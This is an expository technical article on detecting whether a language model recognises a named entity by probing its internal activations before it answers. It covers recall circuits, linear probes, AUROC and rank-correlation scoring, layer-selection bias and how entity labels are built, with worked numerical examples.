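# Reading a language model's familiarity with an entity from its activations before it answers

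## What happens inside a model when it reads a name

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Before writing the first piece, it runs the whole question through its layers, computing numbers called activations, which carry information about what the question contains. Some of this information concerns the model's familiarity with an entity (a named person, place, work or other thing), meaning how strongly the activations indicate that the entity appeared in its training data. Researchers can read this signal before the answer begins.

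Suppose a language model is asked "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." about the famous Polish footballer, and then the same question about Roman Lewandowicz, a made-up person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, put questions like these, in Polish, to four models of the Polish Bielik family, using 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 made-up names. Of the 2,520 answers, two were refusals, one was hedged, and the rest stated something as fact, so the tone of an answer gives a reader almost no help in telling whether the model knows the name. Some models are more careful. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown Michael Batkin. Either kind of model has to process the name before it responds, and its activations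 may already differ at that point between familiar and unfamiliar names.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A name often becomes several tokens. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits Napoleon into "N", "ap" and "oleon". The model then converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest Bielik model has 50 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

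Every layer of a transformer, the design behind these models, has two parts. The attention sublayer copies information into a token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector by itself, with no access to the others. Both add their output to what is already there, so the vector $x_i^{\ell}$ of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

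$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output and $m_i^{\ell}$ the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, or the hidden state. It follows a token, as *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) puts it, "from initial embedding to final prediction".

Attention only gives a token access to earlier tokens, so the model can't use "oleon" when it processes "N". The earliest place it can combine information from the whole name is the name's last token, called the final entity token. The other important position is the final prompt token, the last token of the entire input. There the model has access to the whole prompt, and it turns that token's vector after the last layer into probabilities for the first token of the answer. Most attempts to read familiarity use one of these two positions.

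### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of what happens between the final token of the entity's name and the final token of the prompt. In outline, early layers add facts about the entity to the vector at the name's final token, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the prompt's final token, and upper layers extract the attribute needed to answer the question.

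Geva and colleagues used fill-in prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They mainly disabled parts of the computation and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

To measure the enrichment, the researchers passed the vector at the final entity token through the model's output stage, as if predicting the next token from it. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "Football". They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. Zeroing out ten consecutive early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 reduced it by about 88%, whereas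 zeroing out attention reduced it by less than 30%, so the facts come mostly from the early MLPs. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* gives an idealised account of how this could work: once a pattern for "Michael Jordan" is active at the token "Jordan", the MLP's weights add the associated facts to the vector.

Blocking attention from the final prompt token to the name in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct token by up to 60%. Blocking its attention in earlier layers to the rest of the prompt, which holds the relation ("is owned by"), lowered that probability by 35 to 45%. The final prompt token therefore receives the relation before it receives the entity.

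The model must then pick out "Apple" from everything else the vector holds about Beats Music. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention sublayer's update to the final prompt token had the eventual answer as its top-ranked token. In the entity's own vector, the same token ranked around 1,000th on average. Attention therefore selects the answer from the vector, since copying the vector unchanged would have left the answer at that low rank.

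Authors divide the process into steps slightly differently, but mostly they are grouping the same operations in different ways. Geva and colleagues count the arrival of the relation as a separate step and treat carrying and extracting the attribute as one. The version with early, middle and upper layers is a restatement from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

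A more serious worry is that the original evidence covers only two old models and only correct answers. Later work supports the general account but revises some details. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models, where early attention merges the name into its last token and later attention moves attributes to the end of the prompt. *Beyond Importance* (2026) confirms late retrieval of the subject in the small version of GPT-2, and adds that the very first MLP sublayer is sensitive to which relation the prompt expresses. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest exception. GPT and LLaMA models behaved as expected, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. This exception matters less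 for reading familiarity, because attention and MLPs write into the same residual stream and Choe and colleagues saw the effect at the same place, the final entity token.

When the name is unknown, the model processes it in the same way, but the early layers add little information about it. Cheang and colleagues give the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model may complete with "Portland". The relation alone makes city names likely, so the model can produce a fluent answer with hardly any information about Brenda Johnston.

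They also measured the shortfall in LLaMA-3-8B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the name and checked how far the output probabilities moved. When the answer had barely depended on the name, the vectors at the name were shorter than for correct answers, about 95% of the length in layers 10 to 15, and corrupting them changed the output less. Transfer from the name to the end of the prompt was also weak, but that follows from how they sorted the answers, so it isn't independent evidence. They sorted by answer rather than by name, but this makes little difference for the most obscure names, because 94% of prompts about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia led to wrong answers that barely depended on the name. A 5% difference in average length would make a poor detector by itself, but vectors of 4,096 numbers can differ in many other ways, and a probe can use all of them.

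### Reading activations with a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. To train one for familiarity, a researcher collects vectors for known and unknown names, labels them, and uses an algorithm to find weights that give the known names higher scores. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the layers of a network do, and they are now routine.

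If the probe works on names it was not trained on, the information is present in the vector and a weighted sum can extract it. Testing on new names is essential because a linear probe with 4,096 weights and 84 training names can fit almost any labelling of those names, even a random one. However, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that trained probes on random labels, which they could reproduce only by memorising, and linear probes memorised less than more complex ones.

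A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and this procedure does not test whether later layers respond to what the probe detects. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained a model on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could sometimes read the property from the model anyway. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list what one may conclude from the mere presence of information as a question that needs care. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as they do in steering experiments.

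A linear probe can also miss information that the model encodes non-linearly, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a case where a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### Scoring a probe: AUROC and rank correlation

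A familiarity probe gives each name a score, and the usual measure of how well the scores separate known names from unknown ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting half.

Suppose three known names score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unknown names score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each known name with each unknown name gives nine pairs. The known name scores higher in eight of them, all except the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

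AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no threshold, so it is easy to compare across models but also easy to read too much into. Acting on the score requires a threshold, and in this example a threshold of 0.5 would misjudge two of the six names.

AUROC also says nothing about order within a group. A score of 1 for every real athlete and 0 for every invented one would have a perfect AUROC, yet it could not place a World Cup winner above a third-division goalkeeper. To test whether familiarity comes in degrees, researchers compare the score with popularity, usually Wikipedia page views, which stand in for how often the model met the name in training. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, which replaces both quantities with ranks and asks how well the ranks agree. Here are five imaginary athletes:

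| Athlete | Page views | Popularity rank | Familiarity score | Score rank | Squared difference of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 20,000 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3,000 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 400 | 4 | 0.40 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 5 | 0.55 | 4 | 1 |

With $n$ entities, no ties, and $d$ for the difference between an entity's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

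A value of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no tendency either way, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed. Using ranks keeps the very large page counts of a few celebrities from dominating the result.

A probe that separates real entities from invented ones may still do poorly at ranking the real ones by popularity. In a follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found that probe scores in Qwen3-14B separate real Polish entities from invented ones, but the scores for real entities have a correlation of only 0.11 with page views. In the largest Bielik model, the correlation was 0.57.

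### Recognising, knowing and answering correctly

Everything so far concerns whether a model recognises an entity. That is a different question from whether it knows the particular fact someone asks for, or whether its answer will be right. People writing about hallucinations (fluent answers that are wrong or have no basis) often confuse the three.

A model can recognise a name but have little other information about the entity, and Anthropic traces some of Claude's invented answers to this. Even for very famous people, a model's knowledge is incomplete. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) measures a model's knowledge of an entity as the share of questions about it that the model answers correctly. Pythia 12B scored 0.67 on twelve questions about George Washington.

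In a sharper example from Cheang and colleagues, a model may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct, and then also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the same strong association drives both answers. Attention runs only backward and both prompts begin with "Barack Obama", so the activations at "Obama" are identical. No probe at the final entity token could therefore tell the right answer from the wrong one. A probe at the final prompt token at least has access to the relation, "studied in" or "was born in".

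Right answers don't require knowledge either. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a model can guess some attributes of an entity it doesn't know.

Chance also affects the answer after the prompt ends, because models usually draw each token at random according to its probability. Brzezinka sampled five answers per famous athlete and had another model grade them. Under the more lenient of two grading schemes, the Bielik model with 4.5 billion parameters was right at least three times out of five for 36 of the 42 athletes, but five times out of five for only 16. For the other 20 of those 36, it gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. Its activations at the final prompt token were the same each time, so a reading taken there could at best predict how often the model would be wrong about that athlete.

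## How a familiarity probe is built

To build a familiarity probe, a researcher chooses a prompt, a token and a layer to read, a classifier, and a way to test the probe. Some of these choices can make the probe look better than it is.

### The prompt

The wording should be the same for every name, so that any difference between two vectors comes from the name. Brzezinka asked "Kim jest ...?" ("Who is ...?") about athletes, writers and musicians, but had to ask "Czym jest ...?" ("What is ...?") about cities because Polish requires it, and probes trained on people did worse on cities in three of the four models. When Brzezinka used one neutral question, "What do you know about ...?", for both writers and cities, a probe trained on writers separated known cities from invented ones almost perfectly, so the wording had caused the drop.

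Gottesman and Geva's probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), reads activations at the entity's name in the sentence "This document describes [s]", where [s] stands for the name, rather than in a question. They put words before the name because the first position of an input often carries biases unrelated to the word there. The prompt ends with the name, so the final entity token is also the final prompt token.

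### The token position

In an ordinary question, the final entity token and the final prompt token are different, so researchers have to pick one. Ferrando and colleagues read the final entity token, as KEEN does. Brzezinka reads the final prompt token. So do Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) in *No Answer Needed*, which uses probes to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly.

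The early layers collect the model's information about an entity at the entity's final token. If the name comes before the rest of the question, as in the KEEN sentence, a single reading at that token works for every question about the entity. But someone has to locate the name first. Gottesman and Geva assume this has been done, and point out that a question like "How does exercise influence mental health?" has no entity to find.

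Every prompt has a final token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons for using the vector at that token: it summarises the whole prompt, at the last layer it is one linear step from the scores for the first answer token, and no generated text has affected it yet.

The main argument against probing the final entity token is that the probe may pick up the spelling of the name. Before the first layer, the vector at that token is the stored embedding of the last piece of the name. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), 97% of the names of places and historical figures took more than one token in the Pythia model, with a median of three. For Napoleon, the starting vector would represent only "oleon", without "N" or "ap". Invented names may well end in rarer pieces than famous ones, and a probe can learn to recognise those pieces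 without using anything the model knows about the entity.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested how well this shortcut works in Gemma 2 2B. They used the length of the input embedding at the entity token, before the model had computed anything, to tell real entities from invented ones such as "Norlandia". This method was right 83% of the time.

Moving to a later layer does not solve the problem, because every layer adds to the residual stream and the original embedding stays in the sum unless some layer cancels it. By contrast, the final prompt token in a fixed template, perhaps a question mark or a marker that opens the model's turn, is the same in every prompt, so its embedding is the same too. Information about spelling can reach that position only through attention. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge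 Is Private*, checked this with probes that separate facts a model knows from facts it doesn't. Before the first layer, their probes at the final prompt token scored an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance.

Brzezinka found slightly better separation at the final entity token but took all the main results from the final prompt token, as the more cautious choice. A probe at the final prompt token is less exposed to the name's spelling, but it can still pick up some of it because attention can copy traces of the name's tokens to that position.

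Brzezinka's probes read familiarity at the final prompt token from about a fifth of the way through the model, although patching experiments in *Relation Before Entity* (2026) might suggest that this token carries little information about the entity until late in the model. In these experiments, researchers copied a vector from one run of a model into another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Each pair of prompts had the same relation but different entities. In early and middle layers, copying the vector at the entity's token changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases, while copying the vector at the final token changed it in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed, with 88 to 97% at the final token and 2 to 4% at the entity's.

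The models differ, but I doubt that alone explains the gap, because the two methods measure different things. Patching succeeds only if the copied vector determines which entity the answer is about. A probe can work from a weak signal of whether the name is known, which is far less information than whose name it is. Attention may pass on this signal well before it passes on facts about the entity.

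### Three linear classifiers

Brzezinka uses logistic regression, probably the most common choice. It turns the activation vector $h$ into a probability that the name is known:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $y_i = 1$ for a known name and $y_i = 0$ for an unknown one, training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

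$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum punishes confident mistakes. The last term, called an L2 penalty, punishes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

The penalty limits memorising, which is a risk because a probe usually has many more weights than training examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which probes models for how they respond to conflicts between values, has 8,192 activations and only 100 examples per probe. It uses this penalty and chooses $\lambda$ without using the test examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also compresses 2,048 activations into 16 numbers before fitting, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. It bases both this compression and the rescaling before it on the training names only, so that no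 information about the test names leaks into the probe. Aijaz and colleagues use ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum directly to the labels by least squares, with the same kind of penalty.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use something simpler, the difference of means. They average the vectors for questions that the model answers correctly, average those for questions that it gets wrong, and take the direction from one average to the other. For familiarity, known and unknown names take the place of right and wrong answers:

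$$w = \mu_{\text{known}} - \mu_{\text{unknown}}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{\text{known}} + \mu_{\text{unknown}}\right)$$

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The score says how far $h$ lies from the midpoint $\mu$, measured along the line between the two averages.

Take a model with only two activations per token. Two known names have the vectors (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two unknown names have (0, 3) and (2, 1). The averages are (5, 5) and (1, 2), so $w$ = (4, 3), its length is $\sqrt{16+9}$ = 5, and the midpoint is (3, 3.5). Now a new name comes in with the vector (4, 3). Subtracting the midpoint gives (1, −0.5), and the score is

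$$\frac{1 \times 4 + (-0.5) \times 3}{5} = \frac{2.5}{5} = 0.5$$

The new name is barely on the known side. By comparison, the two known training names score 2.3 and 2.7, and the two unknown ones score −2.7 and −2.3.

This method needs no tuning and cannot memorise individual names, but it ignores how much each activation varies. Suppose the second activation also varied widely for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The difference of means would still give it a weight of 3, while logistic regression could learn a smaller weight. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to know whether a single, simple direction carries the signal, and a more flexible classifier would make that harder to tell.

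Brzezinka built a familiarity direction for Gemma-4-12B in the same way, by contrasting known athletes with obscure and invented ones. Brzezinka then rebuilt the direction from a subset of the names and tested how well it separated the rest. The AUROC was 0.800, compared with 0.802 for a direction tested on the same names used to build it, so there was hardly any overfitting to those names.

KEEN predicts the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly, a number between 0 and 1, whereas the other probes predict one of two labels. Its input comes from three consecutive layers around three quarters of the way through the model, for example layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. Gottesman and Geva chose this region because earlier work had found that models often extract an entity's attributes there, and they used three layers because the exact place may vary between entities.

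Activations come on very different scales, so KEEN first rescales each one. If some activation ranges from −2 to 6 over the set of entities, a value of 4 becomes (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75. It then averages the three rescaled vectors $\hat{h}_\ell$ into one and applies a weighted sum and a sigmoid:

$$z = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell} \hat{h}_\ell, \qquad f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the squared difference between $f(z)$ and the true share. Gottesman and Geva also tried probes without the sigmoid, but these mostly predicted values close to 0.5.

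A second version of KEEN is easier to interpret. It passes the vectors through the model's output stage, so that each number corresponds to a token in the vocabulary, and learns a weight for each token. In Pythia 12B, tokens such as "Senator", "Quantum" and "Players" raised the estimate, and word fragments such as "lys", "dep" and "ac" lowered it. This suggests that an entity's vector has less meaningful content when the model knows little about the entity.

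The sigmoid doesn't change the order in which a probe ranks names, but it matters when somebody wants to act on the score. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned a direction and a cut-off from trivia questions in Ministral 8B. On questions about cities, the direction ranked well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but the cut-off gave an accuracy of only 0.500. Learning both from the city questions raised accuracy to 0.774. Brzezinka's follow-up study turns scores into probabilities by Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores. These probabilities still refer to the label the probe was trained on. If a probe was trained on real and invented names, an output of 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that the name is real, not that the answer will be correct.

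### The layer

Researchers usually train a separate probe at every layer, or every few layers, and compare them. In the Bielik models, the AUROC climbs steeply between 15% and 30% of the depth and then stays near its ceiling. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their correctness probes did poorly in early layers and stopped improving around the midpoint. Aijaz and colleagues also report a broad plateau from the middle onwards. Some of the best layers were:

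| Source | Model | What the readout separates | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | known and unknown entities | about 9 of 26 | 35% |
| Brzezinka | Bielik 1.5B | famous and invented athletes | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Brzezinka | Bielik 11B | famous and invented athletes | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| Aijaz and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | known and unknown facts | 16 of 32 | 50% |
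| Aijaz and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | known and unknown facts | 39 of 60 | 65% |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | right and wrong answers | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | right and wrong answers | 22 of 28 | 79% |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | right and wrong answers | 76 of 80 | 95% |

Ferrando and colleagues read activations at the final entity token and use sparse-autoencoder latents instead of a probe, which may be why their peak comes earliest. All the other studies read activations at the final prompt token.

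I would not make much of the exact layer numbers, because when many layers score almost equally well, small accidents of the data decide which comes first. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 was best for trivia and layer 40 was best for questions about Olympic medals, but using layer 76 for the medals lowered AUROC by only 0.02 (from 0.794 to 0.772). The results consistently show that the first few layers are a poor place to read familiarity and that most layers from the middle onwards work well enough.

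### Why the best layer looks too good

Trying every layer and reporting only the best one inflates the result, because the best layer's score is partly luck. The size of this effect depends on how much AUROC varies by chance.

Suppose the labels mean nothing, and somebody scores $n_1$ names of one class and $n_2$ of the other by a rule fixed in advance. The AUROC will then scatter around 0.5. It is a rescaled version of a classical quantity, the Mann–Whitney statistic, and its standard deviation is

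$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

Each of Brzezinka's comparisons uses 42 known and 42 invented names, so the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of 0.063. About one time in twenty, it will land above 0.62 or below 0.38 by chance. Brzezinka counts both results as separation, since a score that ranks names backwards is as informative as one that ranks them forwards.

With ten independent layers, the chance that at least one passes this mark is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With fifty, it is 92%. Real layers aren't independent, because each adds a little to the same residual stream, so fifty layers amount to far fewer than fifty separate chances. Cross-validation, which divides the names into groups, or folds, and tests each fold with a probe trained on the rest, raises the chance of a pass. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that it makes chance results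 scatter more widely than the formula predicts.

To measure how well a probe can score by chance, Brzezinka randomly shuffled the "known" and "invented" labels and reran the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer. Across 1,000 shuffles for the probe, the best AUROC averaged around 0.65. The 95th percentile, which serves as the permutation floor, was between 0.721 and 0.742 depending on the model. A probe that reached 0.70 in such a search would therefore be well within the range of chance, even though it exceeds the nominal 0.5. The actual probes reached 0.990 to 1.000, and no shuffle came close to that.

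The floor shows whether there is any signal, but not how much of a high score is luck. To estimate that, Brzezinka split the names in half at random 200 times, each time choosing the layer on one half and measuring the AUROC on the other. The probe's average AUROC was still between 0.977 and 0.993, at most 0.014 below the best layer's.

Other studies that checked found similarly small effects. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing the best layer inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes for correct answers, reports that its usual results were 0.005 higher for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large than results with settings chosen using only the training data.

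These results are consistent with the high permutation floors. Choosing the best layer can inflate the score only slightly when many layers score close to 1, but when there is no signal, the best layer's entire margin over 0.5 is due to chance. Layer selection is therefore a minor concern when comparing famous with invented names, but a serious one for weaker effects in small samples.

The simplest protection is to avoid searching for the best layer. KEEN fixes its layers in advance, and *World Properties without World Models* does the same for some of its tests, using the layer at 60% of the model's depth. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead chose the layer with 10,000 trivia questions that they set aside only for this purpose.

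These steps don't rule out a probe that detects something other than familiarity. To check for this, Aijaz and colleagues tried to predict their labels from question length alone, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.58, and from popularity alone, which gave at most 0.60. When they matched known and unknown questions for length, the AUROC of the probe for Gemma 4 31B fell from 0.890 to 0.831, so length may explain part of its success but not most of it.

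Two prompts that begin with the same name have the same vector at the final entity token, so a probe trained on one has in effect been trained on the other. Gottesman and Geva avoid this overlap between training and test data by splitting their data by entity, with 65% for training, 15% for development and 20% for testing.

### Finding a single latent for familiarity

A probe combines thousands of activations into a score, and its weights are hard to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues looked instead for single directions that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained. These small networks rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a latent, and most latents are zero for most inputs. The training uses no familiarity labels.

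The labels come in when choosing among the latents. For each one, Ferrando and colleagues counted how often it was active, meaning above zero, at the final token of known names and of unknown names. The separation score is the difference:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A latent that is active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7, the difference between the two rates. Latents for unfamiliar names can be found by reversing the subtraction.

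A high average could hide a latent that responds only to, say, basketball. So Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and judged each latent by its worst result. Here is an invented example:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

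Latent A has the better average, but the method picks B because it works for all four types. The method also throws out latents that are active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, since these are not specific to names.

In Gemma 2 2B, the selected latent for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The one for known names was active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Using one latent ignores any information in other directions, but it gives researchers a single vector they can add to the activations to see what the model does.

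Galeone and colleagues tried even smaller parts of the same model, including a single attention head and a single neuron. They class the neuron as an unsupervised readout because nobody trained it to detect invented names. But a layer has thousands of neurons, and picking the one that works normally requires labels. As with layers, the one picked may have scored best partly by chance.

### Measuring how widely activity is spread

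Brzezinka also tested readouts that need no fitted weights. They are based on the idea that a familiar name may strongly activate a few neurons in an MLP sublayer, while an unfamiliar one weakly activates many. The idea comes from physics, where a wave in a disordered material can be concentrated in one place or spread throughout.

If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its share of the total activity is

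$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Two formulas then measure the spread, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy $S$:

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Concentrated activity has a high IPR and a low entropy. The reciprocal, 1/IPR, is roughly the number of neurons that are doing the work.

In a layer with four neurons, one name might produce activations of 3, −1, 1 and 1. The squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the first neuron's share is 0.75 and each of the others has a share of 0.083. If another name produces an activation of 1 in all four neurons, each share is 0.25.

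| Activations | IPR | 1/IPR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 1, 1 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.39 |

In real models, a few neurons have very large activations almost regardless of the input. If we add a fifth neuron with an activation of 30 to both names, the IPR becomes 0.974 for the first and 0.991 for the second. Both now look highly concentrated, and their order has reversed.

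To prevent this, Brzezinka clips the activations, reducing any value above the 99th percentile to the 99th-percentile value. On the smallest Bielik model, the best layer's AUROC for entropy was 0.944 with this setting, but 0.910 when clipping at the 95th percentile, 0.890 at the 99.9th and 0.905 without clipping. The signal is therefore present at all four settings, though the published one gives the best result. Individual layers are much less stable. Layer 22, the best one at the published setting, fell to roughly chance (0.509) when clipping at the 95th percentile.

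These measures need no training, but Brzezinka, who calls them unsupervised, used labelled names to choose the layer and to decide between IPR and entropy. Repeating that selection with shuffled labels gives floors of 0.701 to 0.715, almost as high as the probe's. A user with no labelled names would have to guess the layer, and a bad guess could give a result as poor as layer 22's.

### What a reading costs

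Once the probe exists, using it takes almost no extra compute. The model already computes the activations in the forward pass that processes the prompt, and the probe adds one multiplication per activation. But the user needs access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only through an online service usually don't give.

Judging a model's knowledge from its answers takes much more computing time than reading its activations. Aijaz and colleagues tested models on 1.58 million questions, sampling eight answers to each. For Gemma-4-12B, this took about 39 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. They estimate that reading the activations for all the questions would take less than an hour.

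Training also takes little compute. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed a direction from 10,000 saved vectors in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Running the models to collect activations and answers took far more, about 160 hours of GPU time across their experiments. A familiarity probe can avoid much of that GPU time if its labels come from lists of famous and invented names, because then nobody needs to generate and grade answers.

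A probe doesn't need many training examples. The correctness directions of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues performed robustly with as few as 160 training questions, and 2,560 were enough to match a direction trained on all 48,540. Larger models needed fewer. These figures are only a rough guide to familiarity probes, because they are for directions that distinguish right from wrong answers and that use the difference of means, which requires estimating only two averages. Brzezinka used logistic regression for familiarity probes and trained and tested them on just 84 names in total.

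## The datasets and what counts as knowing an entity

A probe learns whatever its labels encode, so the meaning of a familiarity score depends on how the researcher decided which names count as known. Lists of famous and invented names are easy to make, but a probe trained on them measures something different from a probe trained on graded answers.

Most entity sets label each entity by the model's own answers, the entity's popularity, or whether the entity is real. Leo Barnhorst was a real basketball player, but Ferrando and colleagues class him as unknown to Gemma 2 2B. When they asked the chat version of the model where he was born, it answered "Berlin, Germany". A researcher training a probe to separate real names from invented ones would give the same activation vector the opposite label. Someone ranking names by Wikipedia page views would place him on a scale, probably near the bottom.

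### Labels from the model's own answers

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 entities from Wikidata, a database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete a prompt for each attribute available in Wikidata. A player has up to three attributes (birthplace, birth date and teams), and a film has up to six (director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast). They graded the answers with a fuzzy string match, which tolerates small differences in spelling.

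An entity counts as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer. This makes the classes cleaner, but also easier to separate than the names people ask about in practice, which include borderline cases.

The rule can mistake lucky guesses for knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues accept some mislabelling because they wanted only a reasonable separation. The risk is higher for films than for players because a film has more attributes to guess. Suppose a model guesses each attribute of an unfamiliar entity correctly one time in five (an invented figure). It would get at least two out of three right for 10% of unfamiliar players, but at least two out of six for 34% of unfamiliar films. The opposite error also happens when a model knows a good deal about an entity but not the attributes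 on the list.

Gottesman and Geva keep entities that the model knows only partly. For KEEN they sampled 3,472 entities from PopQA, a collection of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, and generated an average of 5.3 questions about each from Wikidata facts. Each entity's label is the share of its questions that the model answers correctly. The grading is lenient, since an answer may use any recorded alias or level of detail, and the model needs to be right on only one of several versions of a question.

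Pythia 12B answered eight of the twelve questions about George Washington correctly, so KEEN's label for him is 0.67, whereas Ferrando and colleagues' rule would label him "known". The other rows below show the labels he would get with different numbers of right answers.

| Right answers out of 12 | Label as a share | Label under the two-attribute rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unknown |
| 1 | 0.08 | discarded |
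| 2 | 0.17 | known |
| 8 (Washington) | 0.67 | known |
| 12 | 1 | known |

Because the labels are binary, training doesn't reward a probe for scoring an entity with twelve right answers above one with two. The probe may still do so if better-known entities happen to lie further along the direction it has learned.

The share is a noisy label, however, because it rests on so few questions. If a model could answer half of all possible questions about an entity, its share on five random ones would have a standard deviation of

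$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5}} \approx 0.22$$

Labels of 0.4 and 0.6 may therefore differ only by chance, and no probe could predict a chance difference.

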